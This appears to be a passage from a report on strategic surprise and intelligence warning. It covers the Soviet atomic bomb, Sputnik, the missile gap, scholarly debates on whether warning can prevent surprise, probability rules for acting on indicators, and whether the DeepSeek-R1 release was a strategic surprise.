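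Uranium was the Soviet project's main bottleneck. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that in August 1945 Moscow did not know where it would get the uranium. In 1946 it found large deposits in the part of Germany it occupied. By 1951 more than 600,000 people worked on the project, about 200,000 of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe. The American analysts had identified the right obstacle but treated it as fixed. A dictatorship that put the bomb ahead of everything else could overcome it by mining poor ore on an enormous scale.

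By the summer of 1949, the analysts had better information but still did not change their estimated date for a Soviet bomb. A State Department note on the July 1949 estimate cited definite proof of a large Soviet program to make heavy water, and signs that a plant for extracting plutonium was complete. To make plutonium, the Soviets needed large quantities of either heavy water or pure graphite, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. Either material slows the neutrons in a reactor. If the Soviets relied on heavy water alone, they could not have a bomb before mid-1951. Nobody had heard even a rumor of Soviet graphite, although the note included a warning that a graphite reactor could not be ruled out. The bomb the Soviets tested that August used plutonium, so they almost certainly had a graphite reactor that the analysts had missed.

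Many officials also thought Soviet industry was not capable of building a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, the American bomb program, told Congress in 1945 that the Soviets would need 15 to 20 years. Houghton shows that Groves had consulted the companies that built the American plants. The president of DuPont thought the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build one plutonium plant like the American one, even with the basic plans. According to War on the Rocks, Truman thought they would never succeed.

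Many scientists disagreed. In September 1945, 300 of them at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bomb, warned that another country could have a bomb within a few years. They argued that the American timetable was a poor guide because everyone now knew that a bomb would work. Irving Langmuir, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, told senators it would take the Soviets three years. Houghton thinks officials discounted such warnings partly because the scientists were campaigning for international control of atomic energy. But the scientists had no inside knowledge of Soviet progress either, and an official who heard "three years" from one expert and "twenty" from another had no obvious way to choose between them.

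Soviet spies brought the date of the first test forward. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, supplied a sketch of the American bomb and explained how it used conventional explosives to compress the nuclear material. Holloway thinks that stolen secrets saved the Soviets months or even years, according to the Carnegie Corporation (1995). The newspaper article *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* reported that the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission put Fuchs's contribution at one to two years. If it was two years, the Soviets would have tested their bomb in August 1951 without his help, still almost two years before the CIA's most probable date. Espionage therefore explains at most about half of the error. Steury notes that in an estimate of July 1950, months after Fuchs's arrest, the CIA still assumed that the Soviets had gained nothing from spying on the Manhattan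 Project.

A Rand report quoted in TIME's *Russian Manhattan Project* concludes instead that Americans should have been surprised it took so long, since the Soviets had not started from scratch in 1945. Holloway's account makes this hard to accept, because the Soviet project was little more than laboratory work before Hiroshima, and in May 1945 its leaders were asking for only 400 more people.

### What Washington got right in 1949

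The United States had a safeguard against a wrong forecast. In 1947 Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, assigned the Air Force to detect foreign atomic tests, and by the spring of 1949 its aircraft were routinely collecting air samples over the northern Pacific. On September 3 a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive debris. It was the system's 112th alert, and natural events had caused the previous 111. Despite the false alarms, the staff sent up more aircraft, tested rainwater and asked the British to take samples as well.

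Defense Secretary Louis Johnson suspected that a Soviet reactor had blown up, and a panel of leading scientists had to settle the matter. Truman announced the test on September 23. Stalin had meant to keep it secret and had not known that the Americans could detect it, so the announcement probably surprised Moscow.

The bomb was a strategic surprise by any of the definitions considered so far. The officials responsible were wrong about the date, their plans assumed several more years of American monopoly, and the balance of power shifted. Burr notes, however, that the Soviets had only a handful of usable weapons by the end of 1951. The test helped prompt NSC 68, an April 1950 government report that called for massive military spending. In Lanir's terms, the surprise was mostly situational, since nearly everyone expected a Soviet bomb eventually and knowing the correct date would have helped.

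But the wrong date came partly from a belief that the Soviet Union was technically backward, and that belief persisted after the test. Congress and the press preferred explanations that gave Soviet scientists little credit. Houghton lists spies, captured German scientists, an early start and a reckless disregard for safety among them.

### What Eisenhower knew about Sputnik

Ryan and Keeley (2017), in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, examined the CIA's records and concluded that the agency had accurately warned the president about Sputnik.

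In a National Intelligence Estimate of December 1955, the US intelligence agencies jointly judged that the Soviets could put a simple satellite into orbit by 1958. A month later the CIA's scientific office thought they might do it in late 1956 or early 1957 if they spared no expense. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, told the National Security Council in January 1957 that the Soviets were capable of a launch early that year, and a second national estimate in March gave 1957 as the date. In May Dulles showed Eisenhower photographs from the U-2 spy plane of a new missile site at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan, from which Sputnik later flew. Eisenhower's staff secretary recalled him saying he had been worrying about a Soviet satellite for three years or more.

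Ryan and Keeley were writing in the CIA's own journal, and their verdict favors the agency, but the dated documents support their main point. The documents also show the limits of the warning. The estimates described what the Soviets were able to do, and early 1957 passed without a launch. In a 1958 review, the CIA admitted that it had correctly judged the capability but "had not predicted that the Soviets would launch a satellite". It also had no firm date. On July 5, 1957, Dulles wrote to the Pentagon that the evidence was too thin even for a statement of probability, although the CIA now introduces its Sputnik documents by stating that its analysts reported an imminent launch in June 1957.

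Eloise Page, who collected scientific intelligence for the CIA, recalled that her unit knew by May 1957 that Sputnik would launch between September 20 and October 4. The colonel in charge of missile analysis refused to circulate this because it came from the Soviets, and he didn't believe anything they said in public. She bet him a case of champagne and won. She may have remembered the dates as more precise than they were, since the earliest such report that Ryan and Keeley could find is from July and gives only September or October.

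### Right about the satellite, wrong about the reaction

A firm date for Sputnik's launch would probably not have changed Eisenhower's policy. In 1955 his administration chose the Navy's Vanguard rocket to launch an American satellite over an Army rocket based on the existing Redstone missile. Vanguard was still under development and would be ready about a year later, but it could carry better instruments and kept the satellite separate from secret missile work. Eisenhower also wanted a peaceful scientific satellite to establish that any country could fly over any other in space, so that spy satellites could follow. Sputnik set that precedent when it passed over countries around the world and no government objected.

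Eisenhower accepted the technical forecast but discounted several officials' warnings about the political consequences of coming second. Richard Bissell of the CIA urged in 1954 that the United States go first for prestige. Nelson Rockefeller, then a presidential assistant, wrote in 1955 that the country must not lose this race. Even the policy paper that Eisenhower approved that May mentioned the psychological benefits of being first.

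The public also had some notice. The Soviet government announced in 1955 that it would launch satellites, and in the summer of 1957 a Soviet scientist told the press that the first would go up within months. Few Americans took these statements seriously. Major General John Medaris, who ran the Army's missile program, later wrote that until Sputnik it was fashionable to credit any Soviet achievement to a few captured Germans. The rocket alarmed people more than the satellite, because a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit might also carry a nuclear warhead to an American city.

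The CIA had told only a few senior members of Congress what to expect. Two committees received eight briefings on Soviet missiles in 1956 and 1957, but the satellite forecast does not appear in the records. Representative William Minshall of Ohio accused the agency of being "asleep at the switch", almost certainly without ever having heard about its warnings.

Eisenhower told reporters on October 9 that Sputnik did not worry him at all. He had good reason to say so, partly because of the U-2 photographs, but these were secret. In November Dulles advised him to reveal that the United States could photograph Soviet missile sites, and he declined. By then the Soviets had launched a second, much heavier satellite with a dog on board. On December 6, in the first attempt to launch a Vanguard satellite, the rocket exploded on the launch pad in front of the press. The Army put up the first American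 satellite on January 31, 1958, using the kind of rocket the administration had passed over in 1955.

A government can thus be right about a rival's capability and still be unprepared for how people react to it. Eisenhower treated the satellite as a scientific project, while voters, allies and legislators took it as evidence of which country was ahead. He could have prepared them with little effort by briefing more of Congress and explaining in advance that the Soviets might go first and why the United States was taking longer. He learned little about Soviet rockets from Sputnik, although commentators who called DeepSeek-R1 a "Sputnik moment" in 2025 meant a rude awakening.

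### ARPA, NASA and the schools

The shock of Sputnik changed American institutions within a year. In February 1958 Defense Secretary Neil McElroy created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) to take charge of advanced military research, starting with space and missile defense, where the Army, Navy and Air Force had been running rival programs. Congress created a civilian space agency, NASA, that summer. In September Eisenhower signed the National Defense Education Act, which provided about $1 billion over four years for student loans, graduate fellowships and the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. The CIA set up a task force on guided missiles and built direct links with American missile manufacturers, whose engineers could help it interpret Soviet tests.

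ARPA addressed a real weakness, since rivalry among the services had wasted money and nobody was responsible for research that fitted none of their missions. It soon lost most of its space projects to NASA and the Air Force and turned to other work, including the detection of nuclear tests and, from the early 1960s, computing. Its best-known product, the computer network from which the internet grew, began operating in 1969 and had nothing to do with satellites. ARPA's success therefore shows that an agency free to fund long-term research was worth having regardless of Sputnik, not that the alarm of 1957 was justified.

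The education law was based on a weaker diagnosis. The Soviets went first because they used a large military rocket while the Americans had chosen a slower program. The quality of physics teaching in American schools had little to do with it. But supporters of federal aid to education had been pressing for it for years, and Sputnik gave them the votes. The country could use more scientists and linguists whether or not it was behind in space.

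### The missile gap

The belief in a "missile gap", a large and growing Soviet lead in intercontinental missiles, distorted policy the most. It had some basis, because the Soviets had successfully tested the R-7, the rocket that launched Sputnik, as an intercontinental missile in August 1957, before the United States had one that worked. But forecasts overestimated how many the Soviets would build.

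| National Intelligence Estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
| --- | --- |
| December 1957 | Up to 10 prototypes ready at some time between mid-1958 and mid-1959 |
| August 1958 | 100 possible in 1960, and 500 in 1961 or at the latest 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |
| Later evidence for 1961 | About four operational launchers |

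The figure of 500 was an estimate of how many missiles Soviet industry could produce if Moscow decided to build them as fast as possible. The CIA's Sputnik forecasts had also described a capability, and they looked like accurate predictions because the Soviets used that capability almost as soon as they had it. They held back on missiles because the R-7 was huge, took many hours to prepare for launch and needed an enormous launch site. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, deployed a few and waited for a better design. Meanwhile he boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and many Americans believed him.

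Analysts underestimated the Soviet bomb program in 1948 and overestimated the missile program in 1958. In both years they had few facts and relied on a general view of the country. Before 1949 they thought it too backward to build a bomb quickly, and after Sputnik they thought it capable of almost anything. Institutional and political interests also affected the estimates. The Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, usually gave the highest numbers, and Democrats, including Senator John F. Kennedy in his 1960 presidential campaign, used the supposed missile gap against Eisenhower's party.

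Eisenhower doubted the missile gap existed and resisted much of the spending people demanded because of it. In November 1957 an advisory panel, the Gaither Committee, had urged him to spend about $44 billion over five years, more than half of it on fallout shelters. He turned most of this down but sped up the missile programs. He could not prove he was right about the gap, because the U-2 had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, its flights there ended when the Soviets shot one down in May 1960, and he kept the pictures secret. The first spy satellites began returning film in August 1960, and analysts used the photographs to lower their estimates of Soviet missile numbers the following year.

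By then Kennedy was president and had ordered faster production of two new American missiles, the land-based Minuteman and the submarine-launched Polaris. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen. The missile gap was only one cause of the buildup, since both programs dated from the Eisenhower years and the Air Force wanted far more than 1,000. But the buildup went ahead after the evidence for a Soviet lead had collapsed. Many historians think Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly because the buildup had left the Soviet Union behind.

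The missile gap is the standard example of overreaction to a technological surprise, and a warning for governments facing a sudden AI advance. Useful measures such as ARPA would have made sense whatever the Soviets were doing, but the case for a crash missile program depended on an unverified estimate of Soviet missile numbers. In October 1961, four years after Sputnik, Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric described in a public speech how far ahead the United States was.

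## Can surprise be prevented by better warning?

Better warning can prevent some surprises, but a government cannot count on it to prevent all of them. Scholars disagree mostly about why warning fails. The school that one of its critics named "orthodox" blames features of evidence, organizations and leaders that no reform can remove. "Revisionists" trace most surprises to specific, avoidable faults, above all a lack of precise intelligence.

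### Betts and the case for inevitability

Richard Betts made the orthodox argument in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that evidence about a rival is usually ambiguous, so analysts cannot reach certainty however hard they work. He also argued that the usual reforms solve one problem but create another, and that they decay as memories of the disaster that prompted them fade. The Israeli unit for challenging the prevailing view had lost staff and rank by 2023, which fits his prediction.

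Betts was skeptical of the popular remedies. If analysts always reported the worst case, they would raise so many alarms that leaders would stop responding. An agency could appoint a devil's advocate, but colleagues soon learn to discount someone whose job is to disagree. A leader could hear rival experts on equal terms, but that would strengthen the wrong arguments as well as the right ones, and a leader without expertise would struggle to choose. Leaders also have little time to read, and Betts recalled that even as a junior member of the National Security Council staff he could not read every analysis relevant to his work.

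After the 1973 war, reformers in Israel wanted a special intelligence adviser to the prime minister, a stronger research department in the foreign ministry and a central office for evaluating intelligence, among other changes. Betts pointed out that the United States already had a counterpart to each, and American analysts had also failed to anticipate the war. He later raised similar objections to "fusion" centers, which bring together analysts from several agencies. According to the CIA's review of his book *Enemies of Intelligence*, he warned that the centers reduce competition between analysts and create new barriers to sharing information.

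Even an accurate warning may not help. Betts's *Surprise Attack* argues that attacks succeed because political leaders disbelieve the warnings, not because intelligence services fail to give them. In a passage that Kitchens quotes in *Crisis and Intelligence*, Betts writes that intelligence collectors seldom make the crucial mistakes, analysts occasionally do, and decision makers do most often. Leaders have reasons to hesitate, since mobilizing an army is expensive and may provoke the war it is meant to prevent.

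*Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?* (2024) reduces Betts's position to a paradox: accurate signals always exist before a major failure, yet failures are inevitable. The existence of accurate signals proves less than it seems to, because an agency that collects thousands of reports will have a few that fit almost any event. The claim that failures are inevitable is about the long run. War on the Rocks reports that Richard Kerr, a former deputy director of the CIA, reviewed the record of US intelligence and found that it had called events correctly about three times in four. If each call were independent, an agency with that record would have less than a 6 percent chance of getting ten in a row right. Over many calls, some failure would be nearly certain even if each one might have been avoidable.

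An average like Kerr's is also a poor guide to rare events. In a footnote, Betts passes on a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950. Every year he denied his worried colleagues' predictions of war, and he was wrong only twice.

### Handel's paradoxes

Michael Handel, who studied the 1973 war, summarized his pessimism about warning in a set of paradoxes. In one of them, a correct warning ends up looking like a false alarm because it prevented the attack. Analysts predict an attack, the government mobilizes, and the attacker, having lost the advantage of surprise, calls it off. Even years later, it may be impossible to tell whether the mobilization deterred an attack or nobody had planned one. Israel's costly alert in May 1973 may have been such a case.

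Another paradox is that the more reckless an attack looks, the less the victim expects it, and so the safer it becomes for the attacker. James Wirtz applies this to the Hamas attack of 2023 in Military Strategy Magazine's *Michael Handel, October 7, and the Theory of Surprise*. Israeli officers accepted that Hamas was planning and training for a large raid, but they dismissed the plan because they assumed it would meet an alert army, against which it would have failed. Because they dismissed it, the army was not alert, and the plan became feasible. The army apparently had no plan for responding to a large surprise attack from Gaza.

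Gat (2024), in *Strategic Surprise—Always?*, goes further than Handel and finds that every attempt by a state to achieve surprise in the 20th century succeeded. Barnea (2025), in *Strategic Surprise*, replies that governments should work to improve intelligence instead of accepting surprise as inevitable. Handel's first paradox also implies that Gat's count may omit failed attempts, because historians may never learn of an attack that a state cancelled because its victim had mobilized. And the rule can hold only for attacks that open a war, since Japan tried and failed to achieve surprise at Midway in June 1942.

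### Pearl Harbor compared with Midway

In a 1987 book, the Israeli scholar Ariel Levite argued that the orthodox school had drawn its lessons almost entirely from failures. He compared Pearl Harbor with Midway, where the same two navies met six months later and the Americans were ready.

After Pearl Harbor, Commander Joseph Rochefort's codebreakers in Hawaii partly broke JN-25, the main Japanese naval code, according to the National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor*. Station HYPO's *The Battle of Midway* (2025) explains that they could still read only a small portion of the messages, but by the spring of 1942 they were issuing daily assessments of Japanese plans. The messages pointed to an operation against a place coded "AF", which Rochefort's team identified as Midway, a small American base northwest of Hawaii. To check, the Americans had Midway radio in plain English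 that its water plant had broken down. Japanese messages soon mentioned that AF was short of water.

Navy codebreakers in Washington read the evidence differently, but Admiral Chester Nimitz, who now commanded the Pacific Fleet, backed the team in Hawaii. He recalled one carrier force from the South Pacific, and crews rushed the damaged carrier *Yorktown* through repairs by May 30. The American carriers were waiting when the Japanese arrived and sank four Japanese carriers for the loss of one.

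Levite concluded that the quality of the intelligence explained why the Americans were surprised in 1941 but not in 1942. They had little evidence about the attack itself in 1941, but the next year they had precise evidence, and both warning and response followed. If he was right, a government should focus on collecting intelligence, since good enough information can overcome the confusion that Betts and Handel describe.

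Betts replied in *Surprise, Scholasticism, and Strategy* (1989) that the comparison was uneven. Before Pearl Harbor the Americans had to judge whether Japan would go to war with them, whereas before Midway they were already at war and needed to know only where and when Japan would attack next. Nimitz could also move his ships without having to persuade a cabinet, alarm civilians or risk starting a war. The objection is sound, and it limits what Midway can teach about peacetime. But Levite's comparison still undermines the idea that noise always hides the signals, because Rochefort's team also faced plenty of noise and removed much of it with a test that only the right answer could pass.

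Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, extended the comparison to many more cases. In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), he finds that preventing an attack requires both precise intelligence about a specific plan and decision makers willing to listen and act. He rejects the common advice to use more imagination or to "connect the dots". According to Burkett's 2017 review in the CIA's journal, Dahl thinks Wohlstetter was wrong about Pearl Harbor, because the Americans had not collected the specific signals that would have allowed them to act. He makes the same argument about September 11, before which officials knew only in general that something was coming. His book lists 227 unsuccessful plots and attacks against American targets between 1987 and 2012, a much broader base for studying successful prevention than Midway alone.

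But foiling a terrorist plot is easier to justify than mobilizing a country. Police can arrest a few suspects without much effort or disruption, and a plot may also fail because the plotters were incompetent. A review published by Air University criticizes Dahl for including the Soviet invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan without explaining how American leaders could have prevented them, even if they had been more willing to consider the intelligence.

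Burkett objects that Dahl blames intelligence failure even when leaders reject a correct warning, on the grounds that the warning was not clear or specific enough. If leaders ignore a precise warning, that should count against the value of precision, but Dahl can always say the warning should have been more precise. Leaders' willingness to listen is just as hard to measure independently, because the usual evidence for it is that they acted.

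### Degrees of success

Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the binary*, argues that both sides are wrong to sort warnings into successes and failures. She splits warning into three tasks: analysts must understand the threat in time, the organization must deliver the warning to people who can act, and leaders must consider it on its merits. She rates each task on a five-step scale of full success, near success, moderate result, significant failure and complete failure.

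| Case in Ikani | Analysis | Delivery | Reception by leaders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COVID-19 in the United Kingdom | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| Russian interference in the 2016 US election | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate |
| Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014, as seen by the EU | Moderate | Near success | Significant failure |

Better analysis would not have helped the Democratic National Committee, because US intelligence knew by 2015 that Russian hackers were inside its network. When an FBI agent called the committee, the switchboard transferred him to a help desk. The employee who later spoke with him wrote only a mild memo, partly out of doubt that he was really an FBI agent. The committee did not cooperate fully until about nine months after the first call.

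Before Russia annexed Crimea, the foreign ministers of Poland and Sweden warned their European colleagues in person. The warning reached the right people, but they discounted it because they regarded both men as hawks on Russia.

For Ikani, a warning can succeed even if it does not stop the event. She counts the American warnings before Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 as a success because the Biden administration received them in time, accepted them and could weigh its options. France and Germany heard similar warnings but were not convinced, partly because American intelligence had been wrong about Iraqi weapons in 2003 and about how soon Kabul would fall in 2021. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road.

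Her scale makes it easier to choose a remedy, since collecting more intelligence wastes money if the warning is stuck at a help desk. It does not remove the hindsight that Wohlstetter warned about, because someone who knows the outcome still has to decide whether an analysis was a "near success". It also does not help an analyst decide beforehand whether weak evidence justifies a warning.

### Misses and false alarms

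Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar in the 1950s, deals with the decision of when to give a warning. A radar operator who reports every faint mark on the screen will miss few aircraft but raise many false alarms. Reporting only the clearest marks has the opposite effect. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and only better evidence reduces both.

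Even a fairly good warning indicator can produce mostly false alarms when breakthroughs are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival has a 2 percent chance of making a certain technological breakthrough in any given quarter. An indicator, such as a sudden halt in publication by the rival's leading researchers, appears 80 percent of the time before a breakthrough and 10 percent of the time otherwise. In 10,000 such quarters, the indicator would precede 160 of the 200 breakthroughs and also appear in 980 of the 9,800 other quarters. There would be about six false alarms for each hit, so an analyst who sees the indicator should put the chance of a breakthrough at 160 out of 1,140, or about 14 percent.

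The same result follows from the odds. The odds of a breakthrough start at 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. The indicator is eight times as likely to appear before a breakthrough as at other times, so seeing it raises the odds to 8 to 49. A second indicator of the same quality raises them to 64 to 49, or a probability of about 57 percent. This assumes that the two indicators are independent, meaning that once it is known whether a breakthrough is coming, seeing one does not make the other more likely.

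The analyst can use two such indicators in different ways:

| Rule for raising the alarm | Breakthroughs caught, of 200 | Breakthroughs missed | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The first indicator appears | 160 | 40 | 980 | 14% |
| Either indicator appears | 192 | 8 | 1,862 | 9% |
| Both indicators appear | 128 | 72 | 98 | 57% |

Issuing a warning only when both warning indicators are present produces nine-tenths fewer false alarms than relying on one, but misses 36 percent of breakthroughs. Issuing a warning when either is present misses only 4 percent, but nearly doubles the false alarms.

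In practice, the assumption most likely to fail is that the indicators are independent. If two newspapers report the halt in publication and both got it from the same researcher, the analyst has only one indicator, and the chance is still 14 percent. Counting the second report as new evidence would raise the estimate to 57 percent, which is far too high. If the analyst instead looks for the second indicator and does not find it, the chance falls from 14 percent to about 3.5 percent, but only if the search would probably have found the indicator had it been there.

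### When acting on a warning pays

A 14 percent chance may or may not justify a response. Let *p* be the probability of the event, *C* the cost of acting, and *L* the loss that acting would avert if the event happened. A government that acts bears *C* whether or not the event happens, while one that waits loses *p* × *L* on average. Acting is therefore better on average when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*.

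If a precaution costs $10 million and would avert a loss of $100 million, the threshold for acting is a 10 percent probability, and one indicator is enough. If it would avert only $40 million, the threshold is 25 percent, and the government should wait for a second indicator. A precaution that costs less than 2 percent of the loss it averts is worth taking every quarter, even without warning. An essay from the Hoover Institution warns that governments neglect such precautions, including vaccine stocks and tighter borders, when they believe reform can make intelligence fail-safe.

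*The Inside Story of the Battle of Midway* (Safford 2020) records an American officer's argument for preparing for a Japanese attack. If the Navy prepared and no attack came, it might look silly, but the ships would have time to refuel and return to their stations. If it did not prepare and the Japanese struck, it would be Pearl Harbor again. Because a false alarm would do little harm and an unexpected attack would be disastrous, Nimitz did not need to be sure the Japanese were coming before he prepared.

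The rule also explains why the cry-wolf effect, in which repeated false alarms lead people to ignore a true one, is so hard to avoid. If the threshold for acting is 10 percent and each alarm has a 14 percent chance of being true, a government is right to act on every alarm, even though about six in seven will be false. Nearly half the time, the first five alarms would all be false. A leader who judges the analysts by results will have lost patience by then. Betts, citing Handel, reports that after the May 1973 alert Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers, even in October, when he was right.

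Analysts may hold back warnings because they know false alarms damage their credibility. The CIA's *Anticipating Strategic-Level Surprise* (2013), a guide for its own analysts, lists the fear of crying wolf among the reasons they are reluctant to warn. Lost credibility is one of the harms of a false alarm, so it belongs in *C*, and responses that take little money or effort are the best way to keep *C* low. The Air Force detected the first Soviet atomic test on its 112th alert because the response to each alert was another flight, which nobody minded repeating.

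Waiting for certainty is also risky. Ikani cites Wirtz's point that every warning problem has a moment after which further warning is less and less useful, because defenses take time to prepare. In terms of the rule, *L* shrinks as the event approaches, so the threshold rises, and a government that waits for better evidence may need still better evidence to justify acting. The evidence also may not improve. Grabo, in *Strategic Warning*, disputes the common belief that signs of an attack become clearer as it draws near. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, criticizes military plans that assume an "unambiguous" warning will arrive, because they give policymakers a false sense of security.

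*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, by Blum and Paté-Cornell, applies probability to evidence from before the 1941 raid, including the Navy's summaries of Japanese radio traffic from July to December and the March forecast of a carrier attack on Oahu. The paper draws on Bayesian updating, as in the example above, and on Markov models, which represent a situation as moving between states, such as from negotiation to preparation to attack. With such a model, analysts must state how strongly each sign points to war, so others can challenge the figure. But someone has to choose the figures, and a scholar who does so today knows which signs turned out to matter. An officer in October 1941 who thought the request for ship positions was ordinary espionage would have given it little weight, and the model would have reproduced the mistake.

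### From attacks to inventions

Nearly all of this theory is based on attacks, and some of its findings are less useful for inventions. The CIA's 2013 guide puts the two at opposite ends of its classification. "Sudden hostile action" is a deliberate, abrupt move by one actor, and it includes the unveiling of a new weapon. "Tectonic transformation" builds up over years or decades without a single controlling actor, and it includes technological revolutions. The guide describes traditional intelligence sources as least useful for this slow kind of change and recommends outside experts and unconventional data instead. An AI breakthrough can be either kind, depending on whether a rival reveals a finished capability all at once or improves in public, one model after another.

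An attack also has a date, so hits and misses are easy to count, but a technology may arrive gradually, and two analysts watching the same progress can disagree about whether the predicted event has happened. The worked example assumed a definite breakthrough. In practice an analyst has to define one beforehand, such as a rival's model reaching a given score by a given date, or no outcome could prove the warning wrong. But new models are released far more often than wars break out, so forecasters can find out how good their indicators are.

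Handel's problem of self-canceling warnings matters less for technology. A general may call off an attack when the victim mobilizes, but a laboratory seldom abandons a promising method because a foreign government has predicted it. Export controls could delay the work and make a correct forecast look wrong, but most preparations would not change the outcome, so the forecast could still be checked. His risk paradox, in which disbelief makes a surprise attack more likely to succeed, applies only partly. Officials may well dismiss a poorly equipped laboratory's ambitions as far-fetched, as American analysts did with the Soviet bomb, but their disbelief does not make the experiment more likely to succeed.

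Dahl's emphasis on precise, last-minute intelligence is the hardest finding to apply to AI. A day's notice would have let Kimmel send his ships to sea, but a government could do little with a day's notice of a new AI model, because building computing capacity, changing export rules or securing networks takes months or years. In a monograph for the National Intelligence University, Proctor (2024) distinguishes several functions of warning. "Exploratory" warning, which tracks broad changes in the threat to guide strategy and spending, suits technology best. His "dynamic" warning, which helps commanders position forces during a crisis, is closer to what Dahl has in mind.

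Dahl's other condition, receptive leaders, applies to inventions as much as to attacks, and so does the danger of a wrong preconception. Of Ikani's cases, COVID-19 is the best guide here, because a virus cannot deliberately deceive anyone and much of the early evidence was public. British planners had expected a pandemic for years, but they expected influenza. They rated its potential impact 5 out of 5, and that of new infectious diseases 3. Much of their preparation was therefore for a disease that spreads differently and for which treatments already existed. A government could make a similar mistake with AI by preparing for a rival with more chips and then facing one with a better method.

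Public evidence helps less than its volume suggests. A rival's papers, product launches and job advertisements give outsiders far more to read than the American officers in Roberta Wohlstetter's study of Pearl Harbor had, but hundreds of articles may all be based on one company announcement. An analyst can then mistake repetition for independent confirmation.

Even if no rival is practicing deception now, one may start later. Axelrod's *The Rational Timing of Surprise* treats new weapons, spies and broken codes as resources that a state risks exposing whenever it uses them to surprise someone, so it makes sense to save them for when the stakes are high. A government that has watched a rival's laboratories publish their best models for years has learned how they behave when secrecy is worth little. If one of those laboratories found something of great military value, its past openness would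 be poor evidence that it would publish again.

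## Was the DeepSeek-R1 release a strategic surprise?

DeepSeek-R1 surprised investors and, by their own account, senior American officials, but few of the specialists who had been following the company. It showed that the US government had expected too much of its export controls. But it did not give China a lasting advantage, so it was not a strategic surprise.

### A year of public notice

DeepSeek is a private company in Hangzhou that grew out of a computerized trading firm. *Beyond the Headlines on DeepSeek's Sputnik Moment* (Goodrich, 2025) reports that DeepSeek bought 10,000 A100 chips in 2021 from Nvidia, the American company whose chips most AI developers use. In October 2022 the United States stopped sales of the most advanced chips to China. Nvidia then made weaker versions for Chinese customers, including the H800, which DeepSeek could buy legally until the United States tightened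 the rules in October 2023.

The company began publicizing its research at about that time. In an opinion article for Institutional Investor, the consultant Angelo Calvello counts more than ten papers before the one on R1. DeepSeek's 2024 papers described most of what went into R1, including the learning algorithm and an efficient model design that the company tested in a model called V2. In mid-2024 a Bloomberg columnist reported that a DeepSeek coding model had impressed much of the technology world despite the chip restrictions and at a fraction of American costs.

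In September 2024 the American company OpenAI released a first version of o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek released a preview of its own model of this kind, R1-Lite-Preview, in November. In late December it released V3, the general-purpose model on which it built R1. The accompanying *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gave V3's training cost and disclosed that DeepSeek had used its R1 models to improve V3's reasoning, so a careful reader could have known of R1 almost a month before its release.

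DeepSeek released R1 as an open-weight model on January 20, 2025. Western news media took nearly a week to notice it. On Monday, January 27, Nvidia's shares fell about 17 percent, the largest one-day loss of market value by an American company up to then. Mok, in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, puts the loss at $589 billion.

Listed this way, the warnings look clearer than they were. Chinese companies were then competing in what the industry called the "hundred model war", and many advertised high scores. Calvello quotes a blog that called DeepSeek a game-changer in mid-2024, but bloggers say that about many products. The November preview and the V3 release were much better signals, because outsiders could test both models.

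### How R1 learned to reason

Matt Sheehan, a China specialist, explains in the Carnegie Endowment's *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money* (2025) that R1 is a "reasoning model", a type that OpenAI pioneered. OpenAI had kept its method secret, but DeepSeek published its own in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

The method is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on questions with checkable answers. A computer can compare the answer to a math problem with the correct one, or run code against a set of tests. DeepSeek had the model attempt each question 16 times and scored each attempt by its final answer, not its reasoning. Training then adjusted the model's weights to make the successful attempts more likely.

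The algorithm grades each attempt by subtracting the group's average score from the attempt's score and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then gets a grade of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one attempt is correct, its grade is +3.87, so the algorithm reinforces rare successes most strongly. If all 16 fail, every grade is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The starting model therefore has to succeed occasionally, which is why R1 depended on V3.

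DeepSeek first trained a version, R1-Zero, in this way, without any human-written examples of reasoning. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high school math contest, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. But its answers also mixed English and Chinese and were hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek added readable examples and more rounds of training.

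| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 (math contest), percent correct | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Codeforces (programming contests), rating | 1134 | 2029 | 2061 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), percent solved | 42.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), percent correct | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| SimpleQA (factual recall), percent correct | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

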